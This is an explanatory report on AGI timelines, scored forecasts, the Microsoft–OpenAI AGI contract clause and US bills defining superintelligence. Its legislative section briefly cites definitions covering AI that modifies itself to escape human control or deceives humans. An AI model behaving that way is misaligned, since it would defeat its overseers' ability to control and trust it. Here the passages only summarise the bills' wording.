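On these estimates, computing power could support several more years of rapid growth, but forecasts past 2030 need another source of progress. For example, if half of the current pace came from growth in computing power and that growth stopped, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight. Better algorithms could make up the difference if AI sped up research enough, but that would be harder if researchers needed more computing power to test their ideas.

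A slowdown could come sooner. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that the fast pace would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, took up a sizable part of the computing budget. A lab can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget by ten far more easily than one that already takes up half its computing power. The same analysis still gave a median estimate of three years to AGI. METR's study of Anthropic found no sign of a major shortage of compute, data or new algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study.

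### From long software tasks to most human tasks

Even a perfect forecast of METR's trend would not give a date for AGI. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that the tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. Witkin also thinks the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased to support the results.

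METR agrees about the tasks, having found that agents do worse on messier work, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. It also compares AI with people who are new to a project. An employee who knows the code might finish a nominal eight-hour task far sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a day of that employee's work.

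METR found exponential growth in other fields too, but the horizons there were at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software and grows at the same rate, that field is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings behind. This would delay AGI by about 27 months if horizons double every four months, or 47 months if they double every seven. If the field improves more slowly than software, the gap keeps widening.

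Naam argues that the gap is widening even inside AI companies. From the labs' own figures, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, the delay would be only 20 months at the faster doubling time, but Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

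On longer tasks, OpenAI's results improved quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports these success rates for its agents on research tasks:

| Estimated human work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that level of success, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks while still failing at some short ones. The 80% figure is more relevant for jobs where someone has to check every result, and many jobs need much higher reliability than that. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

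In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met the standard expected of an employee, although two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability.

The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to automate AI research first, and the resulting systems to learn everything else quickly, so the software trend does not have to carry over directly to law or teaching. But their forecast does depend on whether AI can do the parts of research that are hard to score, such as choosing what to study. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply there because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful.

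## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many older AI forecasts have reached their deadlines, though nobody can yet check those for 2027 and later. Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated benchmark scores and revenue, while famous individuals have often predicted the end of whole professions too soon.

### Todd's review of 18 months

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress. AI experts had done better but still expected too little, and company leaders had expected slightly too much. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

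| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
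| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. He had aimed halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the fast one after it, but progress stayed on the fast one. He had also overlooked that scores on a test tend to multiply early on, rather than rise by a fixed number of points. Going from 2% to 4% is then as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who adds two points to a score of 10% will forecast far too low.

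AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. A finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow supports his argument, and so does his admission that his own numbers were too low. He chose which results to feature, though he did not write the panel questions he answered. Most of the featured results are about benchmarks and revenue, where change was fastest, while GDP and employment get only a few lines. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on either by now.

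### Other scored forecasts

The same bias appeared in a 2022 tournament that Todd had no part in, where 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to be resolved. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results AI later achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%.

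Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either did worse than a formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which suits such a formula. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so people do not underestimate every new technology. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

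Nor does everyone underestimate AI benchmarks. Epoch AI scored the open survey about 2025, in which 421 people took part:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
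| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters had unusually early timelines, but they got FrontierMath almost exactly right a full year before the deadline for which Todd later predicted only 32%.

The survey's respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the true figure, which was at the high end of the growth rates many of them assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

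Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark and far too low for revenue. She raised her revenue forecast for December 2026 to $110 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had almost reached that by July, without counting xAI, so her new forecast may well be too low again, though her range went up to $300 billion.

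### How a scoring rule works

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The most common is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the summer of 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

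Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance, and states 30%, can expect a score of 0.21. Stating 90% to get attention would raise the expected score to 0.57, which is worse. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so judges average over many questions. That is hard to do for someone who makes one bold prediction every few years without a probability.

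### Predictions that came too early

Predictions of human-level AI are nearly as old as the field. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction was specific enough to test, and it had proved wrong by 1985.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known prediction about a profession. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Marcus adds in *Promises are cheap* that some places have a shortage of radiologists.

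Hinton's advice was clearly bad, because a student who followed it would have missed a career in demand. But his forecast was about whether machines would read scans better than people, and the number of radiologists doesn't show whether they do. Even if machines read most scans better, hospitals could still hire more radiologists to handle a growing number of scans or to do the rest of the job.

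Elon Musk's forecast comes in two versions from one interview in April 2024. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes Musk expecting AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", which means the end of 2025. HeraldLIVE (2024) has the looser "probably next year, within two years". Both dates had passed by June 2026, when NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways* reported that Musk thought AI smarter than people in every way was probably a year or two off. His wording had become stricter, since "every way" now included innovation, but he did not suggest that the earlier forecast had come true. (In 2019 he had promised a million robotaxis in 2020.)

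Dario Amodei's prediction about code was late rather than wrong. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may be" writing essentially all of it. Shortly after the first deadline passed in September 2025, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to assess the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's estimate is poor evidence, but by then the forecast had plainly failed for the world's code as a whole.

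Amodei said in October that his forecast of AI writing 90% of code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then limited the claim to many of its teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that staff across the company merged into shared projects, and closer to 90% if every throwaway script was counted. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, put the share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026), though this was an informal remark from someone selling the tool. If he was right, Amodei's six-month forecast came true at Anthropic within ten months, well inside Todd's allowance of six to 18.

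By March 2026, the claim may have been true of the whole industry. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) took that view, but pointed out that people were using AI to write many programs that nobody would otherwise have written. Writing 90% of the lines of code is therefore much less than doing 90% of programmers' work. Redwood Research guessed that even at that share, AI would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive.

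AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by August 2026 and counted four as misses. These were the predictions by Hinton, Musk and Amodei, and one by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only hit was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on an olympiad gold medal by 2025. The site names no author, uses AI models to check its verdicts, and deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Its 20% success rate and Todd's finding that almost everyone was too cautious can both be correct, because each is based on a different selection of forecasts.

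### Does AGI resemble a benchmark or a profession?

The panels' dates are probably too late if AGI is like a benchmark, and the lab leaders' dates are probably too early if it is like a profession. Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He writes that the people who predicted AI would improve very fast have been right, but that the growth, job losses and upheaval many of them also predicted have not appeared.

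The contrast is weaker than it looks, because different people made the two kinds of forecast, and accuracy may depend as much on the forecaster as on the subject. Panels gave numerical forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, while famous speakers predicted the end of professions. When panels forecast the use of AI at work, they were not too early. They expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks, which was too low, and correctly expected little change in employment.

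Revenue does not fully fit the pattern either, because it is a real-world result that even bullish forecasters underestimated. But companies can pay a lot for AI that does only part of a job. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn worldwide is about 3% of what workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn in the United States alone.

AI takes longer to replace a profession than to score well on a benchmark. A benchmark score is an average, so it rises whenever a model improves at anything on the test, but a profession remains until machines can do nearly all of its work. If a job has ten equally important tasks and AI masters one more each year, its average score is 50% after five years and 80% after eight, but an employer still needs a person for the last two tasks. Amodei made the same point about programmers. He thought they would become more productive as long as AI couldn't do some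 small part of their work, though he expected it to take over those parts eventually.

Whether AGI is likely to arrive earlier or later than forecast depends on its definition. If "most tasks" means just over half, the date depends on average progress across tasks, and the record suggests that panels will predict it too late. If it means nearly all tasks, or every human ability, as Demis Hassabis requires, the date depends on the hardest few, and the history of radiology is the better guide. That history suggests a delay under the stricter definitions, as does Naam's finding that AI does much worse on real work than benchmark trends imply.

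### Why AGI forecasts are hard to score

Amodei's forecast was about something countable, but judging it still took months of argument. "The code" could mean all the code in the world, the code Anthropic keeps, or every script that Claude runs once and throws away. AGI is much less clearly defined. Someone who predicts AGI without saying what would qualify can announce success at any time, or move the date without admitting a mistake. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that, as far as he knew, none of the executives who declared a "singularity" in 2026 had defined the word.

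The 2022 tournament's criterion for AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will have an answer, but that answer will depend partly on Bostrom's standards. If the answer is no, it will also reveal little about which group forecasts better, because their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.0081, both close to perfect.

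Participants' accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

Redwood Research wants lab leaders to make more predictions with clear criteria for the next three to 12 months, such as which software tasks AI will be able to do alone. Cotra has published a list of this kind for the end of 2026. She was about 80% confident in each item, so she expects roughly one in five to be wrong. She predicted that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but not a wedding for 100. She also predicted that it would be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That last prediction may be wrong, since AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems by October.

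## A contract that depended on AGI

From July 2019 to April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies therefore had to agree on what counts as AGI and who decides that it has arrived, which forecasters can leave vague. They changed their answers several times, then removed AGI from the agreement.

| Date | Test for AGI | Who decided | How the terms became known |
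|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter definition | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI's website; the contract itself became a court exhibit in 2026 |
| 2023 | Ability to earn investors about $100 billion | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Press reports on documents given to investors |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | Companies' announcement |
| February 2026 | Unpublished, but "unchanged" | As in October | Joint statement |
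| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Companies' announcement; press reports on the size of the cap |

### The board's decision

In 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for a commercial licence and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", as quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. An old version of OpenAI's web page about its structure stated that Microsoft's commercial terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes OpenAI's statement that the "board determines when we've attained AGI."

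The contract stayed secret until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the 36-page document defines AGI almost exactly as the charter does.

The clause was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to Heise's *General artificial intelligence*. It also let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been reached, although OpenAI would gain from an early declaration. OpenAI could then keep its best system to itself or license it to someone else on new terms. Microsoft would have wanted the declaration to come as late as possible.

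The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Finance chief Amy Hood also expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from its Azure cloud service than from its investment, according to a July 2019 email that the technology news site GeekWire found in court filings.

The board was less free in practice than the web page suggested. GeekWire reports that Microsoft had supplied 85% of the outside investors' money, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure and other major decisions. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) reports that the board voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him five days later, after Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

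While Altman and others were choosing new directors, they asked Satya Nadella for his views. He objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors, and one person he suggested later joined the board. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reported from the trial. Still, Microsoft had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, and it had some influence over who would make it. A board that declared AGI against Microsoft's wishes would probably have faced similar pressure, and might have faced a lawsuit over the meaning of "most economically valuable work".

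### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023. Almost two years later, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to the passage Willison reproduces, documents OpenAI had given to investors put this total at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

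The test was probably meant to prevent OpenAI from declaring AGI before its investors could be paid. OpenAI capped their returns, and it would have had to show that its systems could earn enough to pay them up to that cap. An early declaration would still have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft, but only after OpenAI had met this condition. In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

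Profit is attractive as a test because auditors already check it. A court can establish that a company has earned $100 billion without defining intelligence. But profit depends on costs and competition as well as on what a system can do. Suppose an AI system does work that customers value at $300 billion a year and costs $100 billion a year to run. If only one company has such a system, it might charge $200 billion and reach the threshold in one year. If three competitors offer equally good systems, they will push the price down towards $100 billion and almost eliminate the profit, even though the system does the same work.

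Profit also depends on spending. A company that puts all its income into training its next model makes no profit, however capable its current one is. The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If the test required actual profits, the system that Altman expected by the end of 2026 could not have counted as AGI under the contract, even if it could do every job.

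The reported wording is hard to check because it requires only the ability to generate $100 billion, which OpenAI's board could have claimed years before the money came in. Anyone checking the claim would have had to forecast prices, costs and competition, and to know whether to subtract the cost of training future models. Some news reports shortened the test to a model that "generates" $100 billion, which would be easy to audit but is probably not what the investors' documents described.

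Reports also conflict about what Microsoft would have lost. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Piedmont Exedra, covering Nadella's testimony, reports that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in the technology after AGI, and that the 2025 restructuring added one. The second account is more credible because OpenAI's 2025 announcement presented post-AGI rights as new. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a contractual dispute as almost inevitable because the terms were so opaque and so much money was involved.

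### The expert panel

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit arm into a more conventional company, and it needed Microsoft's approval. It was also in a hurry, because an investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year, according to GeekWire. The two companies signed a Microsoft–OpenAI memorandum in September, which was not binding, and announced the final terms on October 28. OpenAI (2025) set out which rights would still depend on AGI:

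| Term | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers | AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or 2030 if earlier |
| Compute thresholds for Microsoft if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Declaration of AGI |
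| Microsoft's licence to models and products | 2032, with or without AGI |

OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. This fixed the most obvious fault of the 2019 clause, which had let OpenAI decide whether it had reached AGI even though it stood to gain from saying so. A declaration would also matter much less, because Microsoft, which had previously risked losing OpenAI's best models, would now keep them through 2032.

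The announcement did not define AGI, name any experts or explain who would choose them, though the contract may have covered all of this. The published process began only when OpenAI declared AGI. The panel could therefore stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but the announcement described no way to respond if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it.

OpenAI still had reasons to declare AGI early. Once the panel agreed, OpenAI would owe Microsoft no share of later revenue, and it could keep its research methods to itself and sell its models through other clouds. Microsoft would have lost less than OpenAI saved, because it now owned about 27% of OpenAI. Each dollar OpenAI saved would have left Microsoft about 73 cents worse off. Microsoft also had one reason to want an early declaration, since the compute thresholds applied only until then.

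### Dates and a cap instead of AGI

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main competitor in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft wrote that the October terms still applied, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. The incentives therefore stayed the same. The companies evidently wanted to head off any suggestion that the Amazon deal had weakened Microsoft's rights. Their statement did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether they were using the charter's wording, the profit test or something newer.

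The disagreement over Amazon continued after the statement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* summarises reporting by The Information that Microsoft worried OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud might break the Azure contract. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated a new agreement themselves.

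The companies announced the new terms on April 27. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from OpenAI's models. The Decoder put that share at 20%.

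The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and Field (2026) came to the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. OpenAI's web page *Our structure* no longer mentions any exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights.

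A declaration of AGI can no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and OpenAI now knows the most it will have to pay. The Information later reported that the cap was $38 billion, according to GeekWire. Spread evenly from the signing to the end of 2030, that is about $8 billion a year, a rough estimate of what a one-year change in the date of AGI could have been worth to the two companies.

Greg Brockman's "AGI era" remarks in September had no effect on the payments or the licence because the April terms were already in place. Under the October terms, lawyers might have had to decide whether the remarks were a declaration that the panel should examine.

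### Lessons for regulation

Microsoft accepted the AGI clause easily in 2019, when few people expected it to matter, but wanted protection from it as AGI seemed to come closer. Legislators who define AGI in a law should likewise expect the argument over the definition to be fiercest when AGI seems near, which is also when the law is supposed to take effect. They should give as much thought to who decides whether AGI has been reached as to how it is defined. The contract included the charter's wording from the beginning, but left the decision to a board whose own organisation stood to gain.

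The case is weak evidence that AGI cannot work as a legal trigger. OpenAI never formally declared AGI under the contract, so the panel never had a declaration to verify. A disagreement about Amazon's cloud prompted the final renegotiation, and the parties dropped the AGI clause as part of a wider bargain.

OpenAI and Microsoft were also unusually well placed to replace it, because both knew a great deal about the models and were willing to trade. A state can impose a duty without a company's consent. It can appoint a judge or regulator with no financial stake in the answer and require the company to hand over evidence. Courts regularly apply standards as vague as "reasonable care", but a neutral judge would still need a workable definition and would have to rely partly on what the company disclosed about its own models.

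OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit humanity was central to Musk's lawsuit, but the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so nobody had to rule on whether any system was AGI. The Information reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The lawsuit therefore does not show how well a court would decide whether a system is AGI.

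Dates and caps worked for the two companies because they were dividing money. They are less useful to a government that wants safeguards in place before AI can do something dangerous. A law requiring those safeguards from 2030 would be two years late if the dangerous ability arrived in 2028, and would make companies take precautions five years early if it arrived in 2035.

The 2019 clause had a financial purpose, but it was also meant to serve the public by keeping AGI under the control of a nonprofit instead of its commercial partner. The people it was supposed to benefit took no part in the negotiations that ended it. If OpenAI builds AGI before the end of 2032 and releases it as a model or product, Microsoft will have a licence to use it.

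## AGI and superintelligence in laws, bills and official reports

A public body can use the word AGI or superintelligence to order a study, to put duties on developers or to ban a technology. US federal texts from 2025 and 2026 include all of these uses:

| Text | Status | What it applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2026, Section 1535 | Law since December 2025 | The Pentagon | Study and a report to Congress |
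| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 | AI above a set amount of training compute | Disclosure, federal testing, fines |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced in September 2026 | AI that outperforms people, or has any of six listed traits | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

If the two bills have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

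### Definitions for study and testing

The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy for the US military each year. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the fiscal 2026 bill would make the Pentagon set up a panel on the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. The bill became law later that year. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, the Pentagon had until April 1, 2026 to create this Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading, study its risks and what adversaries are developing, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count the committee among the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions.

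Section 1535 imposes duties only on the government, so a private company cannot violate it. If the committee's members disagree about whether some system is AGI, they can put both opinions in their report.

Official reports can also define their terms loosely, because they create no legal duties. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for a group of governments, is mainly about "general-purpose AI", a category based on the range of tasks a system can do, not on whether it matches people at them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. That description becomes useful when legislators try to ban recursive self-improvement.

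The bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme that tests the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Under the bill's text, as Congress.wiki reproduces it, nobody could deploy such a system commercially without meeting requirements that cover details of its training and architecture. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

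The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence", but these duties apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they meet that definition. Developers can calculate how many operations they used. Summaries of the bill differ on the definition. Congress Docket describes superintelligence as AI with long-term autonomy, "superhuman cognitive performance across domains", and the potential to modify itself to escape human control. In LegisLetter's version, matching people across most domains is enough, so a system that did no better than people could be superintelligent under that version but not under Congress Docket's.

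### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. The bill would also pause work on other advanced AI, identified by training compute, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

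Under Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill to ban artificial superintelligence, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This maximum applies only in some cases, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* in the Los Angeles Times. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

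The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed during September. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. A press release from Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The September 23 press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains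 or tasks.

Most versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, regardless of how it compares with people at other tasks. The early summary gives "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as an example, while the later press release mentions only overthrowing it. The difference is large because a hacking tool could undermine a government without being able to overthrow it.

The introduced bill has a second, much broader ban. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of six traits, each called a "superintelligence precursor characteristic." The bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The six include "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call also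 lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

### One model under each wording

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, could be legal or illegal depending on the wording:

| Wording | Where it appears | Is GPT-6.2 Astra illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Summary, September 3 | Very probably |
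| Can "surpass human intelligence" | Press release, September 3 | Depends on what intelligence means |
| "Exceeds" people "across most domains" | Press release, September 23 | Arguable against ordinary adults, probably not against professionals |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks | Introduced bill, in Stan's description | As above, but with two ways to count |
| Could disempower humanity | Introduced bill | No sign of it |
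| Can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Introduced bill, precursor list | Probably |

The September 3 summary sets the lowest bar, because "match" includes ties and "a broad range" can be less than half. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, matched or beat professionals in most GDPval comparisons, which covered 44 occupations. That very likely counts as a broad range, so a newer and generally more capable model would probably be illegal even if it were compared with professionals.

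Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" means that ties no longer count. This alone would have cut GPT-5.2 Pro's GDPval score from 74% to 60%. "Most" also requires a count, and the bill's sponsors have not said publicly which people to compare the system with. GPT-6.2 Astra probably knows more law, chemistry and history than the median adult, so it might exceed that person in most academic subjects. But when Hong tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, none met the standard expected of an employee. A prosecutor might win by comparing the system with ordinary adults on school subjects, but a defendant would have the better case if the comparison were with professionals doing whole jobs.

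The phrase "domains or tasks" adds another choice. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains containing 100 tasks, with 60 of the tasks in just four domains. A system that outperforms people on every task in those four domains, and on no others, outperforms them on most tasks but not in most domains. If either count is enough for a conviction, whoever divides the list into domains and tasks partly decides what is illegal.

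The precursor list hardly depends on comparisons with people. In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents already put in more workdays than people, and the bill's sponsors mention in their own press release that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier labs already develop. This seems right if automating part of the research is enough to violate the bill. If "the process" of AI research means all of it, GPT-6.2 Astra would not "automate" it, because people still choose what to study, but the model could still fall under the ban by greatly accelerating the work.

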